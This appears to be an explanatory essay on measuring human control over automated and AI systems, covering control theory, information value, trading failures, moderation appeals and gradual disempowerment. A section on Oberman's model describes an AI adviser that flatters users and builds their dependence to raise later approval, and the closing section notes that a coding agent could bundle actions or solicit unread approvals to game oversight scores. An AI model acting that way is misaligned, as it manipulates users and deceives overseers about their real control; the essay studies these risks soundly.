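Neither count measures how carefully anyone looked at the work. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described staying active in a session without necessarily thinking about its content. One way to compare human input despite this is to hold the quality of the results fixed, as Olsen and Goodrich do with their threshold. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

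In trading, the number of options quotes grew nearly 28-fold between January 2017 and March 2025. Human input per quote must have fallen unless human input grew as much, which seems very unlikely, though nobody appears to have measured it. The number of events in the audit trail increased by 41% from 2022 to 2024, but this is less reliable evidence because more complete reporting may explain some of the increase. According to the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA reported the system as fully implemented only in July 2024.

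The euro-dollar records from EBS are better suited because they distinguish people from algorithms throughout. For every euro of market orders from algorithms, people placed about €1.90 in 2008 and about €0.20 in 2017. This comparison doesn't require estimating bits, but it still counts a fund manager's order as a machine's if a program carried it out.

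## How many bits does control require?

The EBS comparison divides euros by euros, but most versions of the control-bandwidth ratio count human input in bits and so treat every bit as equally important. Suppose a mayor is as likely as not to veto a $500 million airport. Her choice carries one bit and determines whether the airport is built. The 830 letters that residents send the council about the terminal's carpets contain about a million bits but don't affect that decision.

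Mutual information captures part of this difference, since the mayor's choice shares one bit with the airport decision and the letters share none. But it doesn't measure the stakes, so a veto over the carpets would also share one bit with the carpet decision. Mutual information can also miss power that nobody has to exercise. If planners submit only airports they know the mayor will accept, she never uses her veto, and her approval carries zero bits even though her wishes shaped every plan.

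### What information is worth

Economists measure the importance of information by how much it improves a decision. The value of information Y is the expected payoff from the best choice after seeing Y, minus the expected payoff from the best choice without it:

$$\text{value of } Y = E\Big[\max_a E[u(a,X)\mid Y]\Big] - \max_a E[u(a,X)]$$

X is the state of the world, a is a choice and u is the payoff.

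Suppose the council wants to build its clinic at site B, which is worth $10 million to the town if the ground is clean but loses $20 million if it is contaminated. The chance of contamination is 10%. Site C is worth $5 million either way. Without a test, B is the better choice, with an expected payoff of $7 million. With a perfect test, the council would build at B 90% of the time and at C otherwise, for an expected $9.5 million. The test is therefore worth $2.5 million.

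| Source | Bits about the ground | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Test that is always right | 0.47 | $2.5 million |
| Test that is right 80% of the time | 0.10 | $1.1 million |
| Test that is right 60% of the time | 0.01 | $0 |
| A million bits of comment on the waiting-room chairs | 0 | $0 |

The third test gives some information about the ground, but a bad result raises the chance of contamination only to 14%, and B remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 17%, so the council would build at B whatever the result. Value-relevant information is information that changes which decision is best, and this test provides none. If every sum of money in the example were 100 times larger, the first two tests would be worth 100 times as much but carry the same number of bits.

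### When one source is better for everyone

Anyone who has the 80% test can imitate the 60% test by reversing a third of its results at random. Statisticians call the weaker test a garbling of the stronger one. Nobody has a reason to prefer a garbling, since anyone with the original could add the noise themselves. David Blackwell proved the harder converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their goals, then the second is a garbling of the first. This way of ranking sources is called Blackwell's ordering.

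Many pairs of sources have no ranking, because neither is a garbling of the other. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that would fit a water company with one repair crew. Each morning there may be a burst pipe in the north, one in the south, or none. The company can buy a pointer, which always shows "north" or "south", or an alarm, which rings or stays silent. The table shows what happens on eight typical mornings.

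| Situation | Mornings | Pointer shows north | Pointer shows south | Alarm silent | Alarm rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Burst in the north | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Burst in the south | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The alarm carries more than twice as many bits as the pointer, but it doesn't help a dispatcher decide whether to send the crew north or south, because the two directions are equally likely when it rings. A manager who only has to decide whether to warn customers about a burst needs the alarm and gains nothing from the pointer.

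| Source | Bits | Mornings the crew reaches a burst | Mornings the manager is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Pointer | 0.31 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Alarm | 0.66 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Bit counts can still rule out the source with fewer bits as the better one for everybody, because a garbling never carries more bits than the original. A vote for one name is a garbling of a full ranking, because anyone with the ranking can read off the first choice. A petition total and an opinion poll are generally not garblings of each other, so which one helps more depends on the decision.

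### Information an agent needs to survive

The value of information depends on whose payoffs one uses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to avoid choosing payoffs by defining semantic information as the information a system needs to keep existing. They measure it by scrambling the information the system has about its surroundings.

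Some birds hide food and remember where. If an experimenter moved such birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places and more of them would die. Swapping rocks between fields would not change how long the rocks last. The birds' information about their surroundings therefore has high value, while the rocks' has almost none. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

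The bits that matter, called semantic information, are those that remain after scrambling as much information as possible without reducing the system's chances of survival. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, an animal knows which of two places holds food and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. Only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic information.

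Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method still requires the researcher to choose a timescale and a measure of survival. They use low entropy, meaning the system stays within a small set of its possible states, but they acknowledge that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the method to foraging agents and notes that no formal theory of semantic information is widely accepted.

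An agency could in principle run a similar test by swapping the public comments on two proposed rules and checking whether the final rules came out worse, but somebody would have to decide what "worse" means. A government's survival is a poor standard, because a government may stay in power by knowing a lot about its opponents even if it knows very little about hospital waiting times.

### Requisite variety

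For the narrower task of keeping something steady, bits do set firm limits. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby studied regulators, such as thermostats, that hold a quantity near a target despite disturbances. His law of requisite variety relates the entropy of the outcome O to the entropies of the disturbance D and the regulator's response R:

$$H(O) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) derives the law from the standard properties of entropy. It assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

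Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should stay at 0. Each day a shock moves it to one of the eight positions with equal probability, a disturbance of three bits. An operator who can turn the dial by any number of positions can always bring it back to 0. If she can only leave it alone or turn it by four, her responses have at most one bit of entropy, so at least two bits of variation remain. Even with her best responses, the dial ends up in each of four positions equally often.

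*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) explains that disturbances count as the same if one response can counter them all. An umbrella, for example, deals with thousands of patterns of raindrops. This makes the law much less alarming for anyone overseeing a complicated system, because only the number of different responses the situation requires matters.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". Its argument is that the number of ways agents can behave grows with the number of agents and tools, while people's capacity to respond stays fixed. It requires oversight O and agent behaviour A to satisfy

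$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O). The condition therefore always holds, even for an overseer who ignores the agents and tosses coins, so no one can use it to show that oversight has failed. An overseer who can only stop the agents or let them continue has one bit of variety, which is enough if stopping them in time always prevents the harm.

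### How much observation can add

A regulator also needs to know which response to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, which observes it first. Let ΔH be the amount by which control reduces the system's entropy, X the system's initial state and C the controller's state after observing it. Then

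$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The open-loop term is the most entropy that any fixed action can remove, whatever the odds of the system's initial states. Each bit of observation can therefore remove at most one more bit of entropy. The table applies this to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off.

| What the controller can do | What it observes | Most entropy it can remove |
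|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone or flip it | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Leave the switch alone or flip it | The position, correctly 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Leave the switch alone or flip it | The position, always correctly | 1 bit |
| Press a reset button that always turns it off | Nothing | 1 bit |

The reset button makes observation unnecessary. How much information a controller needs therefore depends on its available actions as well as on the system.

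A controller can remove entropy without reaching its goal. A switch that is certain to be on has zero entropy, even if everyone wants it off. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a more general class of costs.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* shows that a controller can also waste its information by overreacting. Suppose a ministry measures the gap between each district's funding and its needs, and the true gaps and measurement errors are normally distributed with equal variance. Each measurement then carries half a bit. If the ministry adjusts funding by the full measured gap, it replaces the old gap with its own measurement error, so funding is typically as far from needs as before. Adjusting by half the measured gap shrinks the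 typical gap by 29%, which makes full use of the half bit.

### When errors grow by themselves

Some errors grow if nobody corrects them, as when a broom balanced on a hand starts to tip. In a linear system, the error is a combination of modes, patterns that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor λ every step. Modes with a factor larger than one in size are unstable. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can keep such a system's errors within bounds only if it receives information at a rate

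$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits per step, where the sum covers the unstable modes.

Suppose an error doubles every step, and a random disturbance then shifts it by up to 0.1 in either direction. The controller initially knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. With one bit, it can learn which half the error is in, which narrows the interval to 0.5. Doubling widens the interval to 1 again, and the disturbance widens it to 1.2. The controller can shift the interval towards zero but can't narrow it without more information. If it instead receives one of three possible messages each step, or 1.58 bits, it can divide the interval into thirds.

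| Step | Width with two messages (1 bit) | Width with three messages (1.58 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.61 |

The uncertainty grows forever with one bit per step, which allows two possible messages, but settles at 0.6 with three. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that controlling an error that grows by a factor of a each step takes ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number, if the number of possible messages is the same every step. If message lengths can vary, an average only slightly above one bit is enough to control an error that doubles each step.

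For any factor below two, one bit per step is enough, even if disturbances are occasionally enormous. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, the bit usually shows which side of the target the error is on. At scheduled times, it shows whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and checks larger and larger ranges until it finds the error.

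### Growth matters, and the number of decisions does not

The minimum rate in the theorem depends on how fast errors grow and how many grow independently, not on how many decisions the system makes.

| Behaviour of one uncorrected error | Minimum bits per year |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by itself | 0 |
| Grows 5% a month | 0.8 |
| Doubles every week | 52 |
| Doubles every second | 32 million |

The dealer's program described earlier sent 20,000 quotes whenever a share price moved. If its only growing error is one mistaken estimate that doubles every minute, correcting it takes just over one bit a minute, the same as for a program that sends 20 quotes. If each of its 2,000 options had a separate error that doubled every minute, correcting them all would take 2,000 times as many bits.

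This also helps assess Tang's complaint about elections. Choosing one of eight candidates every four years sends one of eight messages, or at most three bits. Even if voters could use those messages perfectly to correct a single error, they could control it only if it grew less than eightfold between elections, or about 68% a year. An outbreak that doubles every week grows far too fast, since controlling it takes more than 200 bits over four years. Tang is right that elections alone can't supply that many bits, but a weekly count of cases can.

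A high rate is not always enough for control. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* (Sahai and Mitter) describes a channel that reports an error to infinitely many digits but loses half of its messages at random. Suppose the error grows by a factor of 1.5 each step. A run of k lost messages has probability (1/2)ᵏ and multiplies the squared error by 2.25ᵏ. Since 2.25 × 1/2 is more than one, the average squared error grows without limit, despite the channel's infinite capacity. Someone who only watched the system through this channel would do much better, because missing a message would not make the next error larger. Short, regular reports may therefore be more useful to a ministry that has to act on them than detailed reports that often fail to arrive.

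The theorem also gives only the information rate needed to keep errors from growing forever, and keeping a system close to a target takes more. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves that the information rate must at least equal the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. If a switch flips by itself once a day on average, keeping it off 70% of the time takes at least 0.5 bits a day, 90% takes at least 2.5, and 99% takes at least 6.5. Unlike the original theorem, this bound also covers noisy and nonlinear systems.

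### From one controller to a society

Nobody can do the same calculation for a country, because many offices, firms and households act at once, each with different information. Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, described the general problem of allocating limited data rates among several controllers as essentially open. They solved a simpler version and found that the answer depends on the task. When two chaotic systems must stay synchronized, one can do without information if the other receives twice as much. In controllable linear systems, each part has its own minimum, and extra information elsewhere can't make up for a shortage. If ministries are like the second case, sending more data to the treasury doesn't help a health ministry that receives too little, and a national total of bits would hide the shortage.

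The calculation also needs a model of how errors grow. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) covers controllers that know the growth factors only to within a range. Suppose an error lies between 1 and 1.5. If the controller knows that the error doubles, the next error lies in an interval of width 1. If the factor could be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, the width is 1.5, so the controller needs more bits to narrow it down. Economists disagree about whether some errors, such as a rise in inflation that the central bank ignores, grow at all. The required rate may also depend on the size of the error. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that in nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point is a fundamentally different problem from bringing it back from far away. The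 rate that keeps an economy near full employment may therefore not be enough to bring it out of a depression.

All these results take the target as given. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that one group may be in control of a situation while another is not. If half of a country wants inflation at 2% and the other half wants 4%, a central bank that holds it at exactly 2% gives only the first half what it wants. More frequent price data would help the bank hit either target but not choose between them.

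Even when people agree on a goal, they have to communicate it. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats the human feedback used to train AI models as a limited channel, in which people's values shape their judgments and those judgments shape their ratings. It derives a minimum error that depends on the channel's capacity and that more data can't remove. The derivation uses a standard result called Fano's inequality. The inequality implies that if people might have any one of 100 equally likely goals, and everything they communicate provides only three bits about which one it is, the recipient will identify the wrong goal at least 40% of the time.

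## Does a falling ratio mean that people are losing control?

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and an official checks 100 claims at random. On average, she finds one of the ten mistakes. If the software later decides 100,000 claims a day with the same error rate and she still checks 100, she again finds about one mistake, but now out of 1,000. This is the strongest argument for treating a falling control-bandwidth ratio as a warning. When machine decisions multiply and human input stays the same, each bit of human input has to cover more decisions.

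The case is strong here because every mistake needs its own correction. If the software instead gets 5% of all claims wrong because it misreads one form, a sample of 100 claims has a better than 99% chance of including one of these errors at either volume, and a single repair fixes the rest. A falling ratio matters most where the extra decisions go wrong in new ways, as the data-rate theorem also suggests.

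### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also steer them simply by being needed. Firms must pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

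If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. Wages would shrink, so people would have less influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as in some states funded by oil revenue. Using those taxes to support everybody would shift the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

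The argument assumes that AI can replace people in almost every role, and that votes and property rights would weaken once people lost their bargaining power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so this weakening is not inevitable.

The control-bandwidth ratio would not reflect much of this process. In the milder of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, people still vote, so they send as many bits as before, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret the laws. A soldier who would refuse to fire on a crowd sends no bits until someone gives the order, so replacing him with an autonomous weapon removes a check on the government without changing any count of human input.

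Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures.

| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share as a separate category; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policy and security forces; how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

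Several of these measures are shares, whose numerator and denominator have the same unit, so they are easier to interpret than bits per decision. Counting "major corporate decisions" still requires a definition of the term. Laws were hard to read long before AI. The effect of democratic procedures on outcomes comes closest to control and is probably the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

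### A thermostat, a flash crash and a missing off switch

A falling ratio of human input to automated decisions doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing control. A thermostat that checks the temperature every ten seconds makes 259,200 decisions in 30 days about whether to run the boiler. If its owner chooses one of 16 settings once a month, she sends at most four bits, or about 0.000015 bits per decision. A newer model that checks every second would cut this ratio by 90% and keep the room at least as close to her setting. If the dial were disconnected, turning it 50 times a day would greatly raise the ratio but have no effect on the room's temperature.

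Trading is a harder case because people can't intervene as fast as machines trade. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash partly to one investment company. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

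High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, they bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

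A person can send about 50 bits in five seconds, but nobody had to send any because the exchange had set the rule for the halt in advance. The halt did not cover individual shares, some of which went on to trade at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators have since added price limits for single shares and set a 15-minute market-wide halt to start when the S&P 500 falls 7%. Such halts occurred four times in March 2020.

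The ratio would have given some warning of the selling program. The same company had earlier sold a similar amount over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, so human input per contract was higher. But with a single extra instruction of about ten bits, the company could have set a minimum price below which its program would not sell. How much of the crash the program caused is disputed, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

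Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no effective way to stop its software on 1 August 2012. According to an SEC order, faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to repair the system, they removed new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. People were sending plenty of input by then, although a switch that cut the firm off from the exchanges would have needed only one bit.

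### Appeals against moderation decisions

EU law gives people a way to correct automated decisions one at a time. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The share of decisions that users appealed depends on which decisions one includes in the total.

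| Decisions over two years | Estimated total | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms, at the June 2026 rate | 9.7 billion | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| All platforms, at the mid-2025 rate | 40 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Eight big social media platforms | 2.5 billion | at most 6.5% | at most 2.0% |

The last row multiplies the 630 million statements that Trujillo and colleagues counted for the second half of 2025 by four. That seems reasonable, because *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found almost the same daily rate for these platforms in the database's first 100 days. The percentages are upper estimates because they assign every appeal to the eight platforms. The database also misses some decisions. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports 16 million challenges to decisions by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024, of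 which 35% succeeded. If the two companies made about as many decisions then as a year later, users challenged 4% of them.

These figures are compatible with very different amounts of control. If only 2% of the eight platforms' decisions were wrong and users appealed all of those, appeals corrected every mistake. If 30% of all decisions were wrong, the same share as among appealed decisions, appeals corrected about one mistake in 15. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Without that review, a drop in appeals could mean that platforms made fewer mistakes or that users had given up.

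A successful appeal restores a post or an account but leaves the rule in place. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms, according to the European Commission. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. In the same period, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But a user can win a ruling even when the platform ignores the case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the platform failed to supply the disputed content and the centre ruled for the user without seeing it.

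### Claude's share of work at Anthropic

People at AI companies now supervise much more machine work. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

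Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. At 40 characters a line and one bit per character, a day's code now contains 180,000 bits. Reading it all at 10 bits per second would take her five hours, not counting the time needed to judge whether it was right. She probably reads only part of it and relies on automated tests and other models for the rest. Her input per line has almost certainly fallen a great deal.

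Whether her control has fallen depends on which mistakes still get through. The company could insert known faults into a sample of changes and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 90% in 2024 and still catch 90% now, they have kept up with faults of that kind. But if there is 45 times as much code with the same fault rate, 45 times as many faults would still get through. The 26% figure has another weakness because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. If those models misjudge who led a piece of work, the people relying on the estimate may not notice.

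### Being able to act and getting what one wants

Empowerment measures how much a person could affect the world, rather than how much information she sends. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different histories the person could bring about. The owner of the disconnected thermostat dial has zero bits of empowerment over the temperature, however often she turns it.

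*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person can have a lot of empowerment and still get nothing she wants. Suppose she has three moves and one of four possible goals. One interface lets her flip any one of seven switches at each move, or none, but blocks all four goals. It allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A second interface freezes the switches but lets her reach any one of the four goals, at any of the three moves, or none. It allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the first interface. An app with hundreds of colour themes but no way to see posts in date order would be a milder example.

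One might instead measure the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens, called goal revelation. It is zero for the switches and two bits for the second interface. But it can be just as high when the connections are wrong. Suppose a lift with two buttons takes passengers to the right floor 90% of the time and otherwise stays put. Its behaviour reveals 0.9 bits about where the passenger wants to go. If someone swaps the wires, it still reveals 0.9 bits, but passengers who trust the labels never reach the right floor.

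| Interface | Empowerment (bits) | Bits revealed about the goal | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches, goals blocked | 9.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Four goals, switches frozen | 3.7 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Lift with correct buttons | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Lift with swapped buttons | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

Lift passengers would soon learn to press the other button. Voters may take much longer to find out that a policy does the opposite of what they wanted, because they get one try every few years and see the results mixed up with everything else that happened.

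Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's measure of human power avoids both failures by starting from success. For each goal g that a person might have, let C_g be the chance that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is then

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is a number above one that favours reliable success over a gamble. Four goals that she can always reach give two bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high power in this sense guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and that empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation. Neither guarantee works in reverse. In 1,000 simulated environments without blocked goals or swapped connections, empowerment and goal revelation still agreed on the best state only 57.8% of the time.

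The power measure requires a guess about how a person would pursue goals she may not have. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a lower limit on goal revelation that needs only two numbers from records of use. If users get what they were after in a share p of sessions, and would get it by chance in a share q, sessions reveal at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

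bits about users' goals. Suppose an app's users have 20 possible goals and the average session happens to satisfy four of them, so q is 20%. If users succeed 80% of the time, the result is 1.2 bits. If they succeed 20% of the time, no better than chance, it is zero. If they never succeed, it rises to 0.32 bits, because the app must be responding to their goals in order to avoid them so consistently. Anyone publishing this figure should therefore publish the success rate beside it. Somebody also has to draw up the list of goals and find out which one each user had, and a goal missing from the list can't affect the score.

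### Control lost through advice

People can also lose control while making every decision themselves. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser whose user follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Some messages simply answer her question. Others flatter her or make her more dependent, and these change ε from one round to the next:

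$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. A user who relies on the adviser rates the same answer higher, so a system rewarded for approval can gain by giving a slightly worse answer now if that answer makes her more reliant later.

In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points and closes 1% of the gap to full reliance. Full reliance would add one point in every round. Reliance does not fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. In sessions of 15 rounds, the later gains from such a message never make up for the lost approval. In sessions of 16 they do, but only if the adviser sends the message in the first round, so reliance rises by just one percentage point. If the relationship has no end, the adviser's best strategy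 is to send 64 of these messages in a row, after which the user follows its advice about 47% of the time.

A check at launch would find no reliance in any of these cases. The user might also send as many messages and make as many choices as before, which would leave the control-bandwidth ratio unchanged. Oberman proves that a fixed limit on ε limits how much the user could lose from then on if the adviser worked against her. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of choices the adviser has already steered.

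The 15-round limit is not a recommendation for real products. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and the model leaves out users who learn from the advice and make a better plan of their own. A driver who follows good directions every day may be happy with them, but she has lost the ability to find the way herself if they become bad.

### Testing an indicator

An indicator of control should change before or during known failures and stay fairly steady at other times. A narrow version of the ratio would have passed this test at Knight, where each customer order produced an average of about 19,000 trades. An alarm set at 100 trades per order could have sounded early in the 45-minute failure. The national ratio of votes to ad requests would not have helped, because it did not change that morning.

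False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose people lose control of a market on one trading day in 1,000, and an indicator flags 90% of those days and 5% of ordinary ones. In 1,000 days it would produce about 50 false alarms and one correct one. Indicators of gradual losses are even harder to assess, because nobody has a completed case to test them against. Researchers could start with countries that came to depend on oil revenue, and check whether the political indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest worsened before citizens lost rights.

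An indicator also has to stay accurate once companies have a reason to improve their scores. A coding agent could bundle ten actions into one script and raise human input per action tenfold. It could also ask for more approvals that users grant without reading. The veterans' hospital in Phoenix reported short waits once pay depended on them, and control scores could become misleading in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using their measure to monitor a system but not to train it, since a system rewarded for its score may learn to raise the score without improving what it measures. Before adopting an indicator, a regulator could test it by paying a team to try to raise it without giving users more influence.

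Finally, two people who count the same activity should get the same number. This does not yet happen even in moderation, where the law prescribes the categories. Trujillo and colleagues compared the EU database with platforms' own reports on how many decisions the platforms attributed to notices from people reporting illegal content. For the second half of 2025, Snapchat listed 1,755,538 such decisions in the database and 2,961 in its report, so the measure of human input differs by a factor of almost 600. Pinterest listed 335 in the database and 1,362 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatically checking every report against the official template before publication. This would catch wrong codes and missing fields, but not two departments counting different things under the same heading, so the researchers also ask for more exact definitions.
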